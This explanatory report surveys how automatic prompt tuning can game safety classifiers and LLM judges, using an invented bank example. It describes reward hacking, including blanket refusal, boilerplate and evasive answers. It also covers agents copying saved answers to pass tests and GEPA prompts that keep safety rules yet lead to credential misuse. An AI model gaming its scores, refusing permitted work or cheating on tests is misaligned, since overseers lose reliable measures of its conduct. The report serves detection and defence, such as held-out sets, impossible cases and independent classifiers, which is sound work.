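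The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judge compared replies from two different models and one side had the apology: the win rate moved by at most 15 points. The judges are also old models, and they compared pairs, whereas a compliance classifier usually labels one reply at a time. But Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness in guard models that label single replies.

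### How far a change of wording reaches

One sentence in a prompt can make the assistant open every reply with an apology, so some replies that the classifier misjudges are very easy to produce. Short edits can also change what the assistant does as well as how it sounds. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harm appears only when the model combines several pieces of information. Adding an instruction to consider that combined harm raised GPT-4.1's share of safe responses from 20% to 76%. On harmless but sensitive questions, the same kind of instruction raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate from 2.3% to 13.3%.

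Prompts probably can't get a model to do everything that retraining can. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. On two of them, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Giving examples from the retrained model to GEPA closed part of the gap.

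Wahi proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its largest possible proxy gap is at least as large as the other's. This gives limited support to the view that prompt tuning is safer than retraining, because the result concerns the worst case, which a search may never find. Applying it also requires showing that the given way of retraining can produce every behaviour that a prompt can.

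### Why distance doesn't measure the risk

Another tempting idea is that a prompt is safe if it hasn't changed the assistant much. Wahi measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d, which is zero when two prompts give every reply the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. If the evaluator's error on a single reply always lies within a range of width M, then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2).

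A small d therefore limits how much the gap can grow, but a large d doesn't mean that the gap will change much. Wahi shows this with an example of three possible replies. All three are worthless, but the evaluator gives one of them full marks.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Distance d | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Starting prompt | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
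| Near prompt | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |
| Far prompt | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |

The far prompt is about 20 times further from the start than the near one, but its gap is smaller because it moves away from the overrated reply. The bound holds for both prompts. The near prompt's gap changes by 0.067, within the limit of 0.082, and the far prompt's gap falls by 0.183, within the limit of 0.374.

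The bank would have trouble using the bound anyway. To estimate d, it would need the probabilities of whole replies, which it may not be able to get from a rented model. Counting edits is not a good substitute because, as Wahi notes, a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does almost nothing. Limiting the edits per round also doesn't limit the total change, because small edits accumulate.

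A second example, with five replies, shows how the position of an error matters. The starting probabilities and true rewards stay the same, but two evaluators make different mistakes.

| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Evaluator that overrates rare replies | Evaluator that overrates the commonest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
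| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward before optimisation is 0.31. Wahi optimises against each evaluator in three ways. The first, a stand-in for retraining, can shift probability freely between the replies. The second draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The third, a stand-in for prompt tuning, can shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and up to a limit. These restrictions are assumed for convenience and are not a finding about real prompts.

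With the evaluator that overrates rare replies, the retraining stand-in raised the true reward to 0.67 before pushing it down to 0.40. Picking the best of n raised the true reward to 0.68, but it then fell towards 0.10 as n grew and reply e won nearly every draw. The prompt stand-in ended at 0.60 because its limited reach kept it from settling on reply e.

With the other evaluator, the prompt stand-in's true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy rose from 0.75 to 0.87, because the evaluator overrated the reply that was already most common. Limited reach protects against errors far from the assistant's current behaviour. But if the bank's classifier already passes the assistant's most common kind of forbidden advice, a few small edits can make that advice even more common.

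### How hard the search looks

A search may miss a classifier error that some prompt could exploit. Suppose one rewrite in 50 includes a phrase that fools the classifier. A search that tries ten prompts, the most in any of Han and Kim's runs, has an 18% chance of trying at least one prompt with such a phrase. A search that tries 100 has an 87% chance.

Optimisers such as GEPA use written feedback to guide their prompt rewrites. If the feedback says a reply was flagged for lacking a risk warning, the reflection model will probably add an instruction to include one, and the assistant may go on naming funds. This feedback makes GEPA efficient at finding real improvements, and it should also make it efficient at finding changes that raise the classifier's score without making replies more compliant, though nobody seems to have measured this for safety classifiers.

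The search must also detect the gain, which is easier with more examples. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran agents on simulated operations tickets under written safeguards, while a program repeatedly proposed deleting one safeguard. In one set of runs, the loop accepted a deletion only if the agent then solved significantly more tasks. When a key safeguard lowered the agent's task success by about 15 points, all six agents stayed protected in loops that tested on 20 tasks, but all six lost the protection in loops that tested on 40.

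The score counted only task success, and the larger test correctly detected a real gain in it. A search that can detect small gains will also detect those from a phrase the classifier misjudges. The bank still needs enough examples to avoid choosing prompts by luck, but adding examples doesn't fix a flaw in the score.

### When exploiting an error is the easier route

Real improvements in guardrail adherence are often hard to get by rewording a prompt. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, rewording mostly moved the refusal threshold. Once a search has found the best threshold, few real improvements may be left, and the easiest way to raise the score could be to elicit replies that only look compliant.

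Early in a search, gains in compliance are more likely to be real. If the assistant breaks the ban because the prompt doesn't state it clearly, stating it clearly is the easiest way to improve compliance. The first gains are therefore probably more trustworthy than the last ones, as in the five-reply example, where the true reward more than doubled before it fell. Wahi warns against treating that rise and fall as a law, because quality can also drop from the start or improve throughout, depending on the errors.

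### Gaming in PrefPO's experiments

Singhal and colleagues at Distyl AI tried to measure gaming in the prompts that optimisers write. They used 148 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a limit of 300 words. GPT-4o had failed each prompt at least once in 20 attempts. TextGrad and PrefPO each used GPT-5 to rewrite every prompt individually over 15 rounds. GPT-4.1 then judged, by majority vote over three runs, whether the resulting prompts added restrictions that the criteria don't contain.

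| Prompts | Judge found gaming | All 20 replies met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

In one case the criteria required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the task allowed. TextGrad's prompts had no statistically significant advantage over PrefPO's on the criteria, so most of the extra restrictions may not have helped.

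This kind of gaming differs from fooling a classifier. A 200-word reply meets a 300-word limit, so the software correctly passed it, but the criteria left out that a user who allows 300 words may want more than 200. Wahi counts such omissions as proxy error too. The equivalent at the bank would be a prompt that bans every mention of a financial product. The assistant would never recommend a fund, but it also couldn't help a customer compare savings accounts.

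The percentages are rough. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that only asked for a response in English, and no human checked its verdicts. It was also told to consider every line, and it had many more lines to flag in TextGrad's prompts, which had grown to 14.7 times their original length, against 4.7 times for PrefPO's. Some of the restrictions are ordinary caution, since a careful writer with a hard limit of 300 words also aims lower.

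The gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is still far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two versions of PrefPO could be. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO shows less gaming because it rewrites only the losing prompt in each pair, so changes are less able to build on each other. They did not test this explanation.

### What gaming a safety classifier would look like

The simplest exploit is blanket refusal. Researchers have seen models drift towards it when training changes their weights. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a model, trained without helpfulness data, that often began its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". The paper describes this as a sign of over-training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes a milder version as a common result of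 safety training, in which the model refuses more harmless requests.

A second form of exploitation is adding reassuring phrases. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), models trained for too long against a harmlessness score answered most of the hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The closest documented case in prompt tuning is a production incident described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, in which the optimiser filled every reply with words the judge scored highly, though that judge was not grading safety.

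Evasive partial answers are harder to spot. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When the probes kept updating, harmful answers gave way to replies that moved to a harmless topic without refusing, seemed to comply but gave no usable instructions, or were garbled. At most 1% of replies were outright refusals. The new replies were less harmful than the ones they replaced, so the training partly worked, but a pass rate alone would not distinguish them from good answers. The same method applied to honesty produced coherent and relevant replies, so training against a classifier does not always lead to evasion.

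All three forms are therefore documented for training that changes weights, but only predicted for prompt tuning against a safety classifier. The prediction is fairly safe for blanket refusal, which requires only that the classifier's score ignore allowed requests. Whether reassuring phrases appear depends on the particular classifier. Evasive answers are the least certain, because the prompt has to make the assistant vague about forbidden topics only, or the accuracy score will fall.

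### Whether readable prompts give gaming away

A tuned prompt is text, so a compliance officer can look for bad instructions in it before customers ever meet the assistant. Biddulph and Carroll provide the best evidence that this can work. Each of their three tasks had a planted loophole:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint.
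- In conversations about mistaken or speculative beliefs, the score rewarded agreeing with users who had trusted AI uncritically before, and correcting sceptical ones.
- In a word game, the model had to criticise its own answers, and a grader that read the criticism was more likely to reject answers whose flaws the model had admitted.

A large majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the strategy. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the score at similar rates mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. One of GEPA's prompts for the conversations openly told the model to check its record of the user, debunk the belief if the user checked advice with professionals, and confirm it if the user acted on advice without review.

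Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. The proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the assistant exploited the score less often. This is an advantage of prompt tuning over retraining, which produces no written instructions to delete.

However, deletion sometimes left behind text that still caused the behaviour. In the multiple-choice test, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. One remaining line described the model as a logic engine built to interact with such a script. The line didn't mention hints, but it made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the conversations, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful human reader would probably notice these lines.

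Reading a tuned prompt also won't reveal a loophole that the model already exploits without being told to, because the search doesn't need to write an instruction for it. In an early version of the word game, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any tuning, so a prompt could benefit from the loophole without mentioning it. The bank has the same problem if its classifier already passes the assistant's usual way of slipping in advice.

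*Masked Erosion* gives a further reason for doubt. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times on a prompt with four written rules against using other people's login details, and scored only task success. GEPA kept every rule word for word, but two of the three final prompts led a weaker model to misuse credentials. The study had only three runs and no classifier, but a compliance officer who checked only that the rules were still there would have approved all three prompts.

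In other runs, So and colleagues asked a language model to make the agent's instructions cheaper to follow. The model rarely deleted a safeguard and instead reworded the checks inside it. On their own, the reworded safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals (95% interval: 8 to 31 points).

The biggest difference between these experiments and the bank's situation is that Biddulph and Carroll knew what the loopholes were. An instruction to confirm conspiracy theories looks wrong to anyone, but an instruction to open with an apology, or to add a risk warning to every reply, looks like good practice unless the reader knows the classifier's weaknesses. Deleting such an instruction and running the prompt again would show whether the classifier's score depends on it, but not whether customers still get investment advice.

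## Gamed scores in production and the checks used against them

Developers who tune prompts in production rarely know in advance where their scores can be gamed. Wahi, who also formalised the proxy gap, reports on this problem from the field in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. The report covers several months of automatic prompt tuning in 2026 for systems that review contracts, check them against policy and rate code.

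"Compliance" in this study means that a contract follows company policy, such as a limit on how long an agreement may run, rather than that content is safe. The systems read contracts and flag clauses that break a rule, so they are more like the bank's classifier than its assistant. None of them had to refuse a harmful request. The same kind of tuning loop can reward a judge's mistakes whatever the judge is grading, including safety, but the study can't show how often this would happen with a safety classifier.

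Wahi used ten test suites. Seven cover contract policy, with 9 to 19 cases each. Two cover general contract review, with 47 and 100 cases, and one covers the quality of 54 code repositories. In the policy suites, each case gets separate scores for classifying the clause correctly, quoting the right passage and giving an explanation that matches a human reviewer's. A language model grades the explanation. All the models came from one company's family, so some of the failures may be peculiar to that family. Wahi ran most measurements only once. The systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

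### A stuffed prompt, a wrong label and an empty rubric

In one policy suite, the judge gave credit to explanations that used certain standard terms. Adding these terms was easier than finding defects more precisely, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that the system put a fixed preamble full of them before every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

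The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the two figures probably cover different numbers of cases. In a suite of at most 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% needs a number of cases divisible by five. The rise still looks too large to be chance. At the bank, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes the assistant open with "In line with our policy on regulated advice" and then name a fund.

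A wrong label caused the most damage to a system's actual work. The software that turned reviewers' feedback into labels searched for a particular string and marked a clause as acceptable if the string was missing, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement without mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled "compliant". The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to eliminate it.

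A better judge would not have helped, because the error was in the answer key. The bank could easily make the same error. If its ticket software marks every request as allowed unless an employee ticks a box, some requests for investment advice will enter the search set labeled as allowed, and the search will reward answering them.

In the third incident, Wahi was tuning a judge instead of a contract system. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced all of the judge's written grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the test software recorded a default score of 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser chose the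 placeholder version. A person found the mistake in an audit.

A safety score has the same fault if the software counts unreadable verdicts, like those Young got from one guard model, as "no violation". Counting them as violations can overstate the number of violations. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA runs, 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations were only replies from which the software could not extract an answer. The bank should report the number of unreadable verdicts separately and stop the search if it rises.

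### Rewriting the judge's rubric

Wahi's code judge was also too generous. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the process. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. Wahi tried to correct the judge in six rounds and measured each on all 54 repositories.

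| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement with the reference score | Repositories matched | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added steps for checking its reasoning | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
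| 6 | Same rubric, with reasoning written before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi's explanation for the last round is that a judge that writes its score first then writes a justification to fit it. Putting the justification before the score prevents this, whereas the judge may not follow a rubric.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The rubric changes moved agreement by at most two repositories in either direction, which is too little to show that they helped or hurt. Writing the reasoning first produced agreement on five more repositories than round 5 and three more than the original. Even if no repository got worse, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The fall in average error from 0.67 to 0.57 gives some further support.

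Another weakness is that a model produced most of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. A judge prompt tuned on 15 repositories agreed with the reference scores on 12 of them (80%), but on only 51.9% of all 54. If these were the 15 that the engineers scored, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but the switch from human to model scores could explain part of it.

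Asking an LLM judge to reason before its verdict would add little expense for the bank and is worth testing against human labels. The finding doesn't apply to a guard such as Llama Guard, which returns a label without an explanation.

### Rules that outrank the judge

Wahi concluded that fixed rules should make the decision, with the judge only advising. The resulting system, PROCTOR, divides the optimiser's work among four agents. A Critic diagnoses the failed cases, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and a Teacher grades the text of that edit. Only the fourth, an Orchestrator, can run tests, open files and apply the edit. In GEPA, by contrast, one reflection model both diagnoses the failures and writes the new prompt.

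Before the Teacher sees an edit, the Orchestrator rejects it if it

- adds more than one example,
- changes more than two instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring),
- tells the system to read files, browse or run commands, or
- breaks the prompt's format or changes the required output.

The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If an edit passes and the Teacher approves it, the Orchestrator applies it, reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. The fixed rules take almost no compute. In one run on the 100-case suite, the three advisers used about 15,000 tokens and the tests used about 45 million.

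By these definitions, the fixed rules would probably have stopped only one of the three incidents. The format rule should catch the empty rubric, which removed the required output. But the stuffed prompt and the deletion of the tax rules were both small edits that raised the pass rate. The bank could close the second gap with a rule that rejects any edit to the sentence banning investment advice.

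*Enmo Safety* uses a fixed rule of this kind to block wording that weakens safety. Such rules need testing too, since this one at first also blocked a harmless conditional use of "do not refuse", and the developers narrowed it during the run.

Han and Kim tested stricter rules, including a gate that checked the three best prompts from each run and accepted a prompt only if it broke no unscored requirement more often than the original did. On HotpotQA the gate rejected all 21 tuned prompts, which erased the gain in accuracy. The main cause was the tight limit on reply length, but the gate was also too sensitive to noise. In three runs the original prompt itself failed when retested because one or two answers had changed.

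The other gate worked during the search, giving a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement and sending the optimiser a note of the violation. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement. Exact-match accuracy fell by 6 points with GEPA and 14 with TextGrad. MIPROv2 made no progress in any of its six runs, because the original prompt broke the format rule in over 90% of replies and scored close to zero. This kind of gate helps only if the starting prompt's replies pass it fairly often.

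### Held-out cases

PROCTOR sets aside a fifth of the cases once, at the start, and reveals only the overall pass rate on them. On the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such a close match unlikely to be coincidence. However, 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and one case more or fewer would have made the gain 15.8 or 5.3 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven policy suites, get no held-out set.

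Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They ran GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations, then tested the result on 500 questions about topics that never appeared in the search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation questions and by 0.079 on the held-out ones. Two more runs gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement was real but much smaller than the validation score suggested.

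Nearly half of the winning prompt was a memorised list of training questions and answers. The list did not improve the score, even on the questions it contained. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the validation and held-out gains to the winner's curse on a small, noisily scored validation set. They also ran GEPA with a single total score instead of a score for each part of the task. The validation score rose by 0.040 on average over two runs, while the held-out score fell by 0.021. This result is a reason to give the reflection model written criticism along with a classifier's verdict.

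*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a smaller gap between tuning and held-out scores. After GEPA tuned a prompt for detecting faulty citations, balanced accuracy rose from 0.700 to 0.800 on 200 tuning examples and from 0.702 to 0.761 on 831 held-out ones.

Held-out cases don't expose an error that the judge makes everywhere. If certain words raise the judge's score, they will raise it on new cases too. The prompt stuffed with such words would probably have passed a held-out test with the same judge.

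### Impossible cases

Some of Wahi's test suites also leaked their answers. In early runs, the systems could open files, and some found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. On the 47-case contract suite, one system scored 100% this way and 68.1% without file access. Across six suites, the runs with copied answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

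A mistake in writing one of the suite's 47 cases exposed the cheating. The case required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract supports that, so a system that passed the case must have seen the answer. PROCTOR now plants such cases and audits any run that passes one.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses the same idea, giving coding agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set. That rate describes a 2025 model, but it shows that impossible cases can detect cheating in large numbers. Such checks don't catch all cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of cheating in code, hidden tests exposed most of it, but in three cases Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests. In the framework paper, Wahi warns that a pass on an impossible case suggests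 cheating but doesn't prove it, since an ambiguous case or a software fault can also produce a pass.

The bank's assistant has no answer key to steal, so it needs a different check. One option is to run the scoring software in every round on the same 20 replies, each of which plainly recommends a fund. If the software starts to score them as compliant, the scoring has broken, as it did with the default score of 3.

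A score that is too good is another warning sign. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of clean replies, a perfectly behaved assistant has only a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of getting through 200 replies without a flag. A prompt that gets no flags may be producing replies in a style the classifier never flags, or it may just be producing more stock refusals. The bank would have to read the replies to find out.

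### The thirteen rejections

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds of tuning and describes each as a bad change that did not go through. The details support a weaker claim.

| Reason | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | The Teacher had approved all six, and the rerun caught them |
| Edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 | A fixed rule caught these before any test |
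| Too many examples | 2 | The Optimizer's own instructions allowed more examples than the rule did |
| Empty rubric | 1 | By Wahi's own account, the automatic selection accepted it and a person found it |
| Passed the impossible case | 1 | The system had read saved answers |

An ordinary optimiser that drops lower-scoring prompts would also have reversed the first six, including one where the pass rate had fallen from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples came from a mismatch between two documents, so they are not evidence about gaming. Only the three edits about files and commands are clear cases of a rule succeeding where a score would not have. Wahi did not run the same tuning without the checks, and no figures show how many good edits they blocked.

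The stuffed prompt and the deleted tax rules do not appear among the 13. Wahi also lists three failures that no fixed rule addresses. The first is a judge that ranks defects in the wrong order, such as the one that failed a system for flagging an illegal 36-month term instead of a stray semicolon. The second is a judge that rejects sound reasoning because it lacks an expected phrase. The third is excessive leniency, which has only a partial remedy that Wahi has not measured. All three are errors of judgement of the kind that a safety classifier makes.

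### A second classifier that the optimiser never sees

Scoring a prompt with an independent evaluator is the most direct way to detect whether it has adapted to its judge. Researchers ran this check several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly outside safety, and many of the gains remained under the independent evaluator.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. They used ProTeGi with either a lenient or a strict judge, then had the other judge score the results. All eight prompts beat the original under the new judge, by 1.0 to 12.1 points out of 100. Prompts tuned with the strict judge transferred less well. With Qwen3-32B answering, the gain fell from 2.8 points under the strict judge to 1.0 under the lenient one. Some of these prompts included rules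 from individual cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to leave out.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used judges from other model families to re-score ten prompts from each of two tuning methods, and the better method stayed ahead under every judge. Because the same model had originally scored both sets of prompts, the comparison could miss gaming common to both methods. Lumer and colleagues had a judge from another company re-score 12 held-out tasks, which gave a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges.

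The clearest case of an unseen judge exposing a gamed safety score comes from training that changes a model's weights. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained visual question-answering models to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusal. With the smallest model, this reward rose steadily, but a much larger model that took no part in the safety training rated the replies almost a point lower on a ten-point scale than before and labelled 42.6% of them as reward hacking.

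In the earlier invented bank example, the classifier misses half of prompt B's violations and so ranks B above prompt A, which breaks the ban less often. Suppose a second classifier catches 90% of A's violations and 85% of B's, and wrongly flags 2% of clean replies. It would flag 7.3% of A's replies and 10.3% of B's, and its disagreement with the first classifier would reveal the problem. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 1,400 advice tickets per prompt, which is feasible because no person has to read them.

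Reviewers can also use the second classifier to choose which replies to read. Of 100 replies from prompt B, the first classifier passes about five that contain violations. If the second classifier's misses are unrelated to the first's, it flags about four of these five, along with about two clean replies. A reviewer would then find most of the missed violations by reading about six replies instead of 93.

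The weak point is the assumption that misses are unrelated. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes, and a classifier that misses the same cases would confirm the wrong ranking. In the framework paper, Wahi makes the same point about panels of judges and adds that new test cases and new judges protect against different failures.

A judge from a different model can also make mistakes. *Enmo Safety* never let a model grade itself, but its judge at first counted summaries that mentioned a hidden instruction as obeying it. After the developers corrected this, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no hidden instructions on a new set of tests, with or without the safety controls. Much of the improvement they had measured on that model came from the judge's error.

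Like a held-out set, the second classifier stays independent only as long as its scores don't influence the search. It would lose that independence if the bank kept sending rejected finalists back for more tuning.

### Allowed requests beside forbidden ones

Yao and colleagues also tried a reward that compared replies with reference answers, so refusing a harmless question no longer scored well. The unseen judge labelled 25.5% of the smallest model's replies as hacking, down from 42.6%, and average quality rose above its starting level at every model size. This supports scoring the bank's prompts partly on whether customers with allowed questions got an answer.

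A score that combines detection and false-alarm rates can still improve mainly through a shift in the threshold. In the *HALLMARK* run, GEPA cut false alarms on held-out citations from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of faulty citations it caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 1.4, and the criterion c moved from about −0.5 to 0. The balanced score was higher, but a developer who cared mostly about catching faulty citations might have preferred the original prompt. The bank should therefore report both rates for every finalist alongside the combined score.

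False refusals and success on harmful requests also need testing on the model that will run the prompt. The clauses that *Enmo Safety* accepted to reduce false refusals were tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5.3-Codex, which had refused no harmless requests to begin with, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7% with the tuned controls. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but the rate rose on every benchmark of harmful requests.

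### Human review of changed rules

A reviewer can compare the tuned prompt with the original and ask why each rule changed. Wahi's test for a new rule is whether it would still be correct if every test case were replaced. A limit on contract length that comes from a published standard passes, but the same limit fails if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. The wording may be identical, so the reviewer has to know where each rule came from.

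Some problems are easy to see by reading the prompt. Anyone would notice the list of memorised answers in the prompt from Lumer and colleagues. *Enmo Safety* accepted a clause that began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", which clearly does not belong in a deployed product.

Its developers also flagged a subtler clause that told the model not to refuse automation requests over concerns such as spam or copyright. The software added this clause whenever a keyword screen found no sign of harm. The clause had passed the automatic tests on both models, but the developers wrote that they would not ship it without human review because the screen might miss a harmful request.

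Later tests supported the concern. The screen missed almost all attacks that disguised words by swapping letters for digits. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks with clauses of this kind in place and none without the safety controls. A second model's rate rose from 12% to 28%. Each percentage is based on only 25 tasks, so the difference is four tasks for each model.

However, people do not judge prompts very consistently. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate tuned prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance. Agreement was poor (Krippendorff's α of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Judging whether a specific rule has weakened is a narrower task and may be easier, but none of these studies tested this. The bank could ask two reviewers to check each change separately and discuss any disagreement.

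Reviewers should also check where a rule appears in the prompt. Wahi's systems got stuck trying to open files they could not reach, and the optimiser added an instruction not to try near the end of a section. This fixed two of the four failing cases, but an earlier line in the same section still told the systems to read a file first. All four cases passed once the new instruction was at the top and explicitly took priority. The bank's ban could become less effective in the same way if tuning puts "always resolve the ticket" above it.

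Even a careful comparison of the prompt's wording can miss a change in behaviour. In the runs by So and colleagues, GEPA kept every rule and the agent still misused credentials. Reviewers therefore need to read replies as well as the prompt, and the replies on which the two classifiers disagree are a good place to start.
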